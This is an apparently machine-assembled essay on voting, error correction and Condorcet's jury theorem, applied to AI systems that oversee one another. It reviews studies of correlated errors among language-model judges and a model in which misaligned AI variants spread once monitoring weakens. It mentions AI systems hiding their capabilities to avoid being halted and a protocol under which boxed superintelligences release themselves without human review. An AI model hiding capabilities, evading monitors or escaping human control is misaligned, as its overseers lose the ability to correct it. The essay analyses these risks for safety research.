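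With ten validators, of which up to three may be traitors, protocols of this kind usually require seven approvals. If four honest validators make the same mistake, three traitors can supply the other approvals. Requiring eight would prevent this, but the seven honest validators could then not approve a good request without a traitor's help, so no threshold protects the group against both problems.

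### What must distinguish the right state

A better voting procedure could not have prevented the generals' mistake, and the same limit applies to any system. Suppose the right value is 1 in one world and 0 in another, while the rule, the starting values, the noise and all later inputs are the same in both. The system then has the same chance a of settling on 1 in each world. It is right with probability a in the first and at most 1 − a in the second, so its probability of being right cannot exceed one half in both.

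The system can do better only if something that affects it differs between the two worlds. This could be the rule, if the designer knew the right value, as with the rule that favours 0s. It could also be the inputs, if what members observe depends on the truth, or the noise, if failures or corrections push towards the right value, whichever that is. Self-stabilizing systems have the same limit, because their designers have already decided which states are legitimate.

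### Finding the initial majority

The density classification task appears to be a counterexample. A ring of cells must end up all 1 if more than half started at 1, and all 0 if fewer than half did. Using an odd number of cells avoids ties. The program does not contain the answer. *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014) points out that no cell has information about the whole system or can act as an organiser.

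Reaching consensus is not enough to solve the task. In *A Toom Rule That Increases the Thickness of Sets*, Gács studied a variant of Toom's rule that brings a finite grid with joined edges to a uniform state from any start. At each step, it applies Toom's rule twice and then turns a cell into a 1 if it, its southern neighbour or its western neighbour holds a 1. Uniform grids of either value stay as they are. But on a 100 by 100 grid, a single row of 1s thickens at every step until it fills the grid, even though 99 per cent of the cells started as 0s. Toom's rule would have left the row in place. Gács removed this deadlock by adding a slight preference for 1s.

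An ordinary vote among neighbours in a ring gets stuck in the same way, but Henryk Fukś showed in 1997 that two rules in succession solve the task. Under the first, 1s behave like cars in traffic, and each moves one cell to the right if that cell holds a 0. This spreads the 1s out without changing their number. The second is a majority vote among each cell and its two neighbours. With four 1s among seven cells:

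```
start      1 1 0 0 0 1 1
traffic    1 0 1 0 0 1 1
traffic    0 1 0 1 0 1 1
vote       1 0 1 0 1 1 1
vote       1 1 0 1 1 1 1
vote       1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

The vote alone would never have changed the starting pattern. After the traffic steps, two 1s are next to each other but no two 0s are, and the vote extends the pair of 1s around the ring. The cells must all switch rules at a time that depends on the size of the ring, so this method is not a single cellular automaton.

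No single automaton solves the density classification task perfectly for rings of every size. The rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin proposed in 1978 succeeds from about 78 per cent of random starts. Nazim Fatès's traffic-majority rules apply either the traffic rule or the majority rule at random at each update, and can make errors as rare as desired given enough time. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and Mairesse, 2011) solves a related task on infinite grids of two or more dimensions, where each cell starts at 1 with the same probability and the system must determine whether that probability is above or below one half.

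In all these cases, the starting values determine the answer. The task defines the majority value as correct. If 51 of 101 cells start with the wrong value, a perfect classifier makes all 101 wrong and erases the 50 right values that could have revealed the error.

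## When agreement is evidence of truth

Majority voting preserves whichever value most members held first, so whether a group ends up right depends on how that first majority arose. If every member polls the whole group, one round settles the outcome, and the group's chance of ending up right is the chance that most members started out right. The French mathematician Condorcet studied this chance in 1785.

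### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two alternatives, one of which is correct, such as whether to convict or acquit a defendant. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives, it has two premises:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- Independence: knowing that some voters are right or wrong does not change the probability that another is right.

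If both premises hold, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its error rate approaches zero.

To find the majority's chance of being right, one adds up the probabilities of all outcomes in which more than half of the voters are right. For 11 voters, this gives

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, with k running from 6 to 11,

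where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 11. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98 per cent.

If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 25 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 2 per cent. In a large group, the share of right votes is almost always close to each voter's chance of being right, so a larger group is more reliable if that chance is above one half and less reliable if it is below.

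The size of the majority matters too. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

This formula does not include the total number of voters. With p at 60 per cent, a majority of one vote is right 60 per cent of the time, whether the count is 6 to 5 or 501 to 500, so it is no more reliable than a single voter. A unanimous group of 11 is right about 99 per cent of the time. But if p is 40 per cent, a unanimous group of 11 is right only about 1 per cent of the time, so its agreement is strong evidence that it is wrong.

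### A cue that misleads everyone

Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. Jurors all hear the same witnesses, and if a witness lies convincingly, a secret ballot does not help. Shared training or a shared method can have the same effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated".

Suppose that with probability c, a misleading cue makes every voter wrong. Otherwise, each voter is independently right with probability a, which is above one half. If wₙ(a) is the chance that most of n independent voters are wrong, the majority's error rate is

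c + (1 − c) × wₙ(a).

Adding voters brings wₙ(a) down towards zero but has no effect on c, so the error rate never falls below c.

Suppose the cue misleads everyone on 10 per cent of questions, and each voter is right two thirds of the time on the rest. Each voter is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. The table compares the majority's error rate with that of a majority of independent voters who are also right 60 per cent of the time.

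| Voters | Independent errors | With the shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| 101 | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| 1,001 | practically 0% | 10.0% |

With 11 voters, the group with the shared cue does slightly better. A quarter of each voter's errors fall on the misleading questions, which makes the voters more reliable on the rest. Shared error becomes a disadvantage only in larger groups, where independent errors would nearly always cancel out.

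A cue can make the majority wrong without fooling everyone. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of the limit, showing that in a very large group, the majority's error rate equals the probability that shared circumstances push the voters' competence below one half. If they never push it that low, the paper notes, the majority of a large enough group is still almost always right. A cue therefore misleads the majority of a large group if it leaves 45 per cent of voters right, but not if it leaves 55 per cent right.

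This makes it hard to rescue Condorcet's theorem by redefining its premises. Votes become independent if one considers only cases with the same shared influences, such as trials with the same convincing liar. But jurors in those trials are probably wrong more often than right. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a tension between independence and competence, and gives a weaker theorem that avoids it. If the voters' competence is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount, larger groups are still more reliable, but their error rate usually does not approach zero.

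Researchers often summarise shared error as an effective number of votes. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n votes fluctuates as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. In the example above, ρ is 1/6, so 11 voters count as about four, and even a million count as fewer than six. Yet the 11 voters with the shared cue were right more often than 11 independent ones. The effective number measures how much information the vote count contains, and it does not predict how often the majority is right.

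### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when several witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable even if none of them is very reliable. A mistaken or lying witness could tell many different false stories, so independent false witnesses would rarely tell the same one. Lewis held that agreement has this effect only if each report has some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour rejected that condition in 1985, claiming that agreement among independent witnesses is enough. Michael Huemer argued against BonJour's claim in 1997, and Erik Olsson published a more general proof against it in 2002.

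The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sketches the proof for two witnesses. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two witnesses' reports that A is true. Assume that the reports are independent in the following sense: once it is given whether A is true, one report does not change the probability of the other. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of A after both reports:

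P(A | E₁, E₂) / P(not A | E₁, E₂) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)].

The first factor on the right is the odds of A before anyone spoke. Each of the others is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the report if A is true divided by its probability if A is false. A report has no credibility of its own if hearing it alone leaves the probability of A unchanged. By Bayes' rule for a single report, its likelihood ratio is then 1. If both ratios are 1, the two reports together leave the odds unchanged, and the same holds for any number of such reports.

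*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* uses the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit 20 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. A witness names Smith with probability 0.2 if Smith is guilty and about 0.089 if Smith is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 2.25. One report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10 to 20 per cent, two raise it to 36 per cent, and five raise it to about 86 per cent, although each witness is wrong four times out of five. If the witnesses name suspects entirely at random, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 10 per cent even if all five name Smith.

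A juror's vote can be treated as a report with a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p). Each vote for a verdict multiplies its odds by this ratio, and each vote against divides them by it, so only the difference between the two vote counts matters. If both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, this gives the formula for a majority of d votes. With only two verdicts, however, two jurors who are wrong always agree. Lewis's argument is strong because witnesses can be wrong in many different ways, and it loses that strength if something draws them all to the same false story.

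### Beliefs that only support one another

The dispute between Lewis and BonJour was part of a larger one about coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason is another belief that needs its own, justification never ends. Coherentists such as BonJour respond to this regress by arguing that the whole system of beliefs is justified first, and single beliefs are justified only as parts of it.

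The isolation objection is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly without any contact with the world. Coherence depends only on how the beliefs relate to one another, so it is unclear why it should be a guide to truth. A related objection is that several equally coherent systems can contradict each other. The two phases of Toom's rule are a simple analogy, since a grid of 0s and a grid of 1s contain equally little disagreement.

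Most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour gave it to beliefs that arise spontaneously, as in perception, rather than by inference. In Paul Thagard's theory, statements that describe observations are acceptable to some degree on their own. This connects the system to the world but concedes much of Lewis's point. Philosophers often classify such theories as weak foundationalism, in which coherence strengthens support that some beliefs already have but cannot create support from nothing.

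Other coherentists question the proof. William Roche argued in 2010 that BonJour only meant that a single report leaves the claim at a probability of 50 per cent. But with ten suspects, a report that raises the probability from 10 to 50 per cent is strong evidence, and two such reports would raise it to 90 per cent. Huemer, who came to think his own earlier refutation was mistaken, proposed in 2011 that a report lacks credibility if, when the other witness does not confirm it, it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. Agreement can then raise the probability. However, a first report would also raise it slightly, because a second witness might still confirm it. Each report therefore has some credibility in Olsson's sense. Ted Poston argues that the result depends on probability theory and does not apply to Thagard's account. Coherentists would then need another way to explain why coherence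 makes truth more likely.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Agreement among language models is good evidence only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

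Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who make mistakes would probably also agree more often than chance. But tempting answers make false reports cluster rather than scatter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

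Kim and colleagues also found that two models agree more in their errors if they come from the same company or share a basic design, and that accurate models agree more even when neither is the case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They calculated how often two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, and called this c_obs. They then calculated how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, c_exp. Their measure of similarity is

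κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

Shared mistakes matter for oversight because a judge tends to approve an error it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

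Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much a panel of judges gains from its size. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single judge, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

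Two comparisons suggest that people share fewer errors than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research on different questions. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent votes. That estimate favours people because answers were judged against the majority view of the same 100 people, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

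Newer models do not seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on picking the better of two answers. The table shows the results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of such judges, and 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains human preferences about the safety of AI answers.

| Judges | RewardBench: average judge | Majority | Error correlation | Safety: average judge | Majority | Error correlation |
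|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% | 0.20 | 65% | 69.0% | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 0.56 | 71% | 68.0% | 0.60 |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 90.0% | 0.44 | 68% | 67.3% | 0.41 |
| All eleven models | 78% | 91.5% | 0.19 | 67% | 71.3% | 0.25 |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet on RewardBench their votes were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent votes. On the safety pairs, their majority was right less often than the average judge. A majority of three can do worse than its average member if judges tend to err two at a time, because the two that are wrong outvote the one that is right.

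Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared error. Three perfect judges scored against a key with 8 per cent of its entries wrong would all get 92 per cent, and their apparent errors would match exactly. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the reference labels and found that the correlation barely changed, but they tested ten much less accurate judges, for which a faulty key matters less. Other evidence is harder to explain this way. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit found possible mistakes in only 5.5 per cent of the answer key, and removing them made little difference.

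Voting can still help when models share some of their errors. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three methods built on the same model classified speakers at council meetings from different kinds of examples. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each method's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote of the three was 87.7 per cent accurate, better than any one of them. In the table above, adding five much weaker models to the six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy on both tests, because the two groups shared few errors. On RewardBench, however, the three best judges alone did better still. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that a program trained to combine forecasts from 15 models gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and hardly favoured the more accurate ones. Such a program needs known outcomes to train on, so it cannot learn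 the weights from the votes alone.

### From factual questions to judgements of value

Most of these tests have an answer key, but AI overseers would also have to judge things like whether a request is harmful or a reply is fair. Condorcet's theorem applies to such questions only if they have a correct answer that does not depend on how the group decides. According to *Jury Theorems*, this does not require moral truths that are independent of people, and a standard that a society has already constructed would be enough. For AI overseers, the standard could be what the responsible humans intend, provided those humans settled it before the overseers voted. Where they have not, it is unclear what would count as a shared error.

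The safety pairs are the most direct evidence on value judgements among these results. The errors of GPT, Claude and Grok were about as correlated on these pairs as on RewardBench, which suggests that shared error extends beyond factual questions. The likely causes, such as similar training data and methods, would affect both kinds of judgement. But each model agreed with the recorded preference only about 70 per cent of the time, and some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the preference was questionable.

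Agreement between models on moral questions does not by itself indicate shared error. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared how often ten models favoured different values across 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair of models. The average of 47 human participants matched the models just as closely. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed with one another on moral verdicts about 91 per cent of the time and mostly agreed with the human majority. In open-ended writing, too, much of the measured similarity between models arises because they are answering the same prompt, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

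The same moral studies show differences between models and people that verdicts and averages can hide. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* found that models and people often gave different reasons for the same verdict, so they might disagree on new cases where those reasons conflict. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), models' ten most common values made up 82 per cent of the values they mentioned when explaining their moral judgements, compared with 35 per cent for people's ten most common values. The models matched human judgements well when nearly all the people agreed, but less well as disagreement grew. A council of several models came somewhat closer to the human judgements than any single model, but a substantial gap remained.

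## The argument that AI overseers would lock in a shared error

Language models share many of their mistakes, and a vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters make. According to the argument for lock-in, models that oversee one another would also keep a shared mistake in place through their own corrections. The argument has four premises:

1. Overseers correct one another mainly by comparing their judgements.
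2. These corrections do not depend on which standard the responsible humans intend.
3. The corrections are strong enough to remove isolated dissent.
4. Most overseers come to share an error.

If all four hold, the error persists, and the group retrains or overrules any overseer that gets the matter right.

Suppose a company runs 100 overseers, of which 90 prefer reports that sound confident and 10 prefer reports that are accurate. In each round, every overseer adopts the standard that at least two of three randomly chosen peers hold. After one round, the number that prefer accuracy falls from 10 to about 3 on average, and after two rounds there are probably none left.

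In the premises, "mainly" and "most" stand for quantities. "Mainly" allows some grounding, but less than it would take to overturn a wrong consensus. In polls of three, that threshold is correcting one member in nine per round. "Most" means enough overseers to put the group on the wrong side of its tipping point. As in any finite group, the error would last a very long time, but not forever.

### Who raised the parts of the argument

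Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that error correction could preserve almost any goals. Once AI can do everything a person can do, an institution could store a detailed description of its values in many places, and digital error correction would keep the copies intact for millions of years. The report's examples include democratic decision-making, reverence for a particular religion, and doing whatever some group of people would have wanted.

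The AI systems that act on these values might still drift from them as they learn. To guard against this, the institution could consult fresh copies that still have the original values, have AI systems re-test one another, or take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. Forethought recommends the vote only against drift that is effectively random. These measures compare a system with its own past or with other systems, so they would protect a bad value as well as a good one. Forethought claims only that such an institution is feasible, though it also finds it plausible that values could stabilise without much deliberate effort.

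Reliability amplification, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2016, uses voting to improve AI systems that usually work but occasionally fail. Three agents discuss a problem, each proposes an action, and they vote for the proposals they approve of. Two agents seldom fail together, just as two copies of a stored bit seldom flip together. For voting to help when only one fails, the other two must be better than chance at recognising a good proposal.

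The scheme depends on failures being rare and random, because voting makes failure more likely on questions where each agent usually fails. Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, security amplification. An error that most overseers share falls under that problem.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has asked how an algorithm can correct errors if the corruption can reach the algorithm itself. In triple redundancy, the component that counts the votes is a weak point. Random faults will rarely hit such a small component, but an adversary would aim for it. Ngo suggested a design without a separate vote counter. In it, copies that agree merge and overpower the others, and the strongest coalition controls the output.

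One reply pointed to the Byzantine generals problem. Ngo answered that the generals each act separately, whereas his copies have to produce one joint output. Another reply proposed a cellular automaton that repairs itself everywhere at once. Ngo liked the model but thought it did not explain how uncorrupted copies could hold a vote that corrupted ones cannot sabotage. A third reply cited a Turing machine by Çapuni and Gács that can compute for as long as desired despite random faults, though its guarantee does not cover faults chosen by an adversary.

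Solving Ngo's problem would make repair stronger but not more accurate. The largest coalition would control the output whether it was right or wrong, and without a central vote counter, people would have no single place to step in.

### A model in which misaligned systems spread

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) derives a tipping point without voting, from competition between AI systems. Mohseni argues that once AI no longer needs people and they cannot impose large enough penalties on it, people will remain as well off as they were before AI only if it is aligned with them. The paper also examines whether that alignment would last.

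In this part of the model, variants of AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share xₐ of its resources to humans and keeps 1 − xₐ. A misaligned variant leaves nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. If z is the misaligned share of the population, it changes at the rate

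dz/dt = z(1 − z)(xₐ − σq).

If q is constant, misaligned variants spread whenever the expected loss σq is smaller than xₐ, the cost of being aligned. But suppose the monitors come from the AI population itself and only aligned ones report misalignment. Detection then falls as misaligned variants spread:

q = q₀(1 − z),

where q₀ is the detection rate when almost every system is aligned. If σq₀ is greater than xₐ, the two kinds of variant grow equally fast at

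z† = 1 − xₐ/(σq₀).

This is the tipping point. Below it, misaligned variants die out, and above it, they take over.

Suppose aligned variants leave 20 per cent to humans (xₐ = 0.2), a sanction removes half of a variant's resources (σ = 0.5), and monitors in an aligned population detect 80 per cent of misaligned variants (q₀ = 0.8). These figures are illustrative. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 50 per cent. An aligned variant always keeps 80 per cent, while a misaligned one keeps more as its kind becomes more common:

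| Misaligned share | Chance of detection | Resources a misaligned variant keeps | Misaligned share then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 64% | falls |
| 30% | 56% | 72% | falls |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | stays the same |
| 70% | 24% | 88% | rises |
| 90% | 8% | 96% | rises |

This process is selection. No system changes its mind, and the population changes only because some variants grow faster than others. In polls of three, members do change their minds. Both have a tipping point because each kind does better the more common it is. Inserting the formula for q into the growth equation gives

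dz/dt = σq₀ × z(1 − z)(z − z†),

which with these figures equals 0.2 × z(1 − z)(2z − 1). Polls of three change a value's share x by x(1 − x)(2x − 1) per round, so apart from the speed the two expressions are identical.

Unlike the lock-in argument, the model assumes that aligned monitors can recognise misalignment and that misaligned monitors never punish anyone, which favours alignment. If misaligned monitors sanctioned aligned variants in the same way, the tipping point would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. The group would then correct aligned and misaligned dissenters alike, as voters do.

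The result depends on how well monitoring works. If q₀ fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the tipping point would drop to 20 per cent, and if q₀ were 40 per cent or below, misaligned variants could spread from any starting share. Mohseni gives a reason to expect such a fall. If people would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, even aligned systems may gain by hiding what they can do, which makes evaluations less informative.

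Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population. Outside monitors who always detected 80 per cent of misaligned variants would impose an expected loss of 40 per cent on them, and the variants would die out whatever their initial share. With the figures above, outsiders would have to do more than half of the monitoring to guarantee this. Mohseni also counts developers who retire an AI model and customers who abandon it as sources of sanctions. Developers currently decide which AI models to copy, so whether Mohseni's model applies depends on how much of that choice they hand over to AI.

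### Feedback from outside the group

Real overseers would not depend only on one another. Failed code tests, wrong forecasts, and audits of sampled past decisions can also provide grounding. In some AI control experiments, a weaker but trusted model and a few human audits have made a stronger, untrusted model safer to use.

If an auditor finds that one overseer rewards a confident tone, the company can correct that case, look for the cause and retrain all 100 overseers at once. A shared error is easier to fix this way than 100 separate errors, because it may have a single cause. Retraining all the overseers together would take the group past its tipping point in one step.

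But someone has to notice the error first, and feedback exposes only errors that affect what it measures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this limit as a proposition in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Suppose a system could behave in two ways that leave the same internal record, but it still pursues its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only that record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help.

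For example, a bibliography entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Ten AI reviewers who read only the bibliography cannot tell whether it does, but they could find out by searching the literature. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found invented references in about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026.

Whether outside feedback refutes the lock-in argument therefore depends on the standard. Overseers who approve broken code will soon face evidence that they were wrong, but those who favour persuasive reports over accurate ones may not if nobody checks whether the reports were true.

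### What overseers can learn from reasons and human texts

Unlike a memory cell, an overseer can give reasons for its judgments. If good reasons persuade better than bad ones, corrections depend on what is right even when they come from other overseers.

The polling model shows how much persuasion this would take. Suppose an overseer that hears two wrong verdicts and one right one adopts the right one with probability s, because the reasons for it are better, while a lone wrong verdict never persuades anyone. When right overseers are rare, each is the only right voice in about three polls per round, so one right overseer leads on average to 3s in the next round. The right view therefore spreads from almost nothing if s is above one third. For smaller values of s, the tipping point is

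(1 − 3s)/(2 − 3s),

or about 29 per cent if s is 0.2, compared with 50 per cent if reasons make no difference.

Even moderately good reasoners could therefore escape a shared error. But a fallacy that persuaded more than one listener in three would overturn a correct consensus in the same way. Persuasion also requires common ground. Overseers that disagree about whether a program has a bug can run it, but an overseer that values accuracy over confidence may have no argument that would persuade peers that value confidence more. If the training process uses only the verdicts and discards the reasons, s is zero, no matter how good the arguments are.

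Forethought also mentions the possibility that institutions that keep doing philosophy might converge on similar behaviour from very different starting points, for instance if there are moral truths that careful reasoning would discover. This would require the institutions to let their members follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion. The behaviour they converge on might still differ from what the humans responsible for them intend.

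Overseers also absorb human values from the texts they learn from. This makes the group more likely to start out right, which counts against the premise that most overseers share an error. Human texts help correct a later error only if retraining keeps using them. If overseers are retrained on each other's verdicts instead, the texts affect only where the group starts.

### The broad basin of corrigibility

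*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) gives a reason to think that small errors would shrink. Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. Most agents prefer successors that share their goals, so an agent with a slightly wrong goal passes the error on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the goals of the people it serves. Even if it understands those goals only roughly, it knows that those people would want its understanding to improve.

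Christiano concluded that corrigibility has "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", so a designer only has to get close enough and the system will move the rest of the way. He compared successive generations of such systems to people walking at the bottom of a ravine, who are in much less danger than people walking on a balance beam. If he is right, corrections among corrigible overseers do depend on what humans intend.

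Christiano also described the picture as a simplification. Some changes that look small would still push an AI out of the basin, and he wrote that learned corrigibility does not by itself protect against failures of robustness. The essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes both Christiano's picture and a similar one by Max Harms, who expects almost-corrigible AIs to help people make them more corrigible. One difficulty is that nobody can measure corrigibility reliably, because it depends on why an AI acted as well as what it did. Training against an imperfect measure could produce systems that only appear to move into the basin.

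Even a corrigible system needs someone to correct it. Ten corrigible overseers with the same wrong idea of what people want would readily accept a correction, but if nobody offered one, they would keep teaching each other the wrong idea. They might ask people for guidance when in doubt, but they would have little reason to doubt an idea they all shared. Corrigibility could still reduce the number of anchors a group needs. If overseers give a person's word more weight than their peers' votes, a few human checks could be enough, much as even a small share of anchors eventually prevails in the voter model.

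### More than two possible values

The results on Toom's rule apply to cells with two values, but an overseer's standard can vary in many ways. When cells can take three values, a rule can remove every finite island when there is no noise and still lose its phase even when failures are rare.

In one example, a row of 0s contains an island of 1s whose right end retreats by one cell per step. A failure inside the island can turn a 1 into a 2. The 2 moves left through the island at two cells per step, and when it reaches the left end, it pushes that end outwards by several cells and disappears. Without further failures, the island runs out of 2s and vanishes. If failures continue, longer islands produce more 2s, and a long enough island grows faster on the left than it shrinks on the right. However rare failures are, an infinite row will eventually contain such an island.

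A misaligned consensus among overseers with many possible standards might therefore be less stable than the two-value models suggest. This is only partly reassuring, because a correct consensus would be unstable for the same reason, and a misaligned consensus that breaks down may not be replaced by a correct one. Overseers also often have to reduce a complex judgement to two options, such as approving or blocking a step.

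Having many good options can even favour a shared error. Christiano's discussion of reliability amplification includes a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents choose at random and those with good answers cannot agree on one, no vote can reduce the chance of a bad answer below 1 per cent. If three overseers choose three different good answers and two make the same mistake, the bad answer gets the most votes even though most overseers were right.

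If standards vary continuously, all the overseers could also drift slightly in the same direction. Comparing them exposes an overseer that moves away from its peers, but not a drift they share. A group that is stable against outliers could therefore still move from a right standard to a wrong one without any disagreement.

### A group that starts out right

If most overseers hold the right standard when they begin to correct each other, the same mechanism would preserve that standard through many generations of models, removing a faulty overseer and withstanding some sabotage. Forethought notes that some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values or liberal democracy to survive in the long run. The lock-in argument therefore depends heavily on its last premise, that most overseers share an error.

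The evidence on correlated errors makes this premise plausible for particular standards, but it does not show that leading models are wrong about most things that matter. The argument does not depend on that, because a group of overseers applies many standards, and each may settle into its own phase, right or wrong. If 98 per cent of 500 standards were right, mutual correction would protect 490 good standards and 10 bad ones, and agreement within the group would look the same for both.

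A right consensus can also become wrong even if no overseer changes, because the responsible humans may learn something or change their minds. The overseers would then treat the humans' new standard as an error. So even a group that starts out right needs a way for people to revise its standards.

### A protocol that keeps humans outside

In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) proposes relying on agreement among AI systems alone. Several very different superintelligences each run in an isolated box. They cannot communicate with people and can interact with one another only through a shared interface. They use it to submit proofs that they are aligned, assess others' proofs, request changes to themselves and report hidden messages. They gain reputation for correct assessments and lose it for incorrect ones. A system leaves its box once it has a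 high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

To decide which assessments are correct, the protocol looks for a "consistent group", the largest set of systems in which every two members agree on at least a share τ of the items. The protocol treats the majority vote of this group as the truth. Humans do not make this decision. Negozio argues that they are slow, that they may be unable to understand the proofs, and that a superintelligence could trick them or use them to influence the outside world.

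The idea resembles questioning students separately about which tyre was flat. Liars who cannot coordinate will give different answers, while honest students will agree. Negozio proves a version of this under two assumptions:

- Honest systems give the right verdict except for independent random mistakes.
- Any two systems of which at least one is dishonest agree on each item with a probability of exactly one half, independently of other items.

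Suppose ten systems judge 200 items and the honest ones make mistakes 10 per cent of the time. Two honest systems agree on 82 per cent of items on average, while every other pair agrees on about 50 per cent. If τ is set at 66 per cent, Negozio's bound gives at least about a 99 per cent chance that the consistent group is exactly the set of honest systems.

The second assumption excludes a shared error. Suppose six of the ten systems have the same wrong idea of alignment, which gives the wrong verdict on 20 per cent of items, and the other four are honest. All ten also make random mistakes 10 per cent of the time. Any two of the six agree on 82 per cent of items, as do any two honest systems, but one of the six and an honest system agree on about 69 per cent. If τ is 75 per cent, the protocol finds two consistent groups and chooses the larger, which has the wrong idea. If τ is 66 per cent,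 all ten belong to one group, and the six outvote the four. In both cases, the honest systems lose reputation on the items where they are right.

Negozio replies that the meaning of "alignment" comes from how people use the word, and that the systems can study a vast record of human speech and writing. He argues that there are infinitely many wrong definitions, so systems that cannot coordinate should not all choose the same one. He also relies on a conjecture that the opinions of intelligent agents converge on the truth as their intelligence increases without limit.

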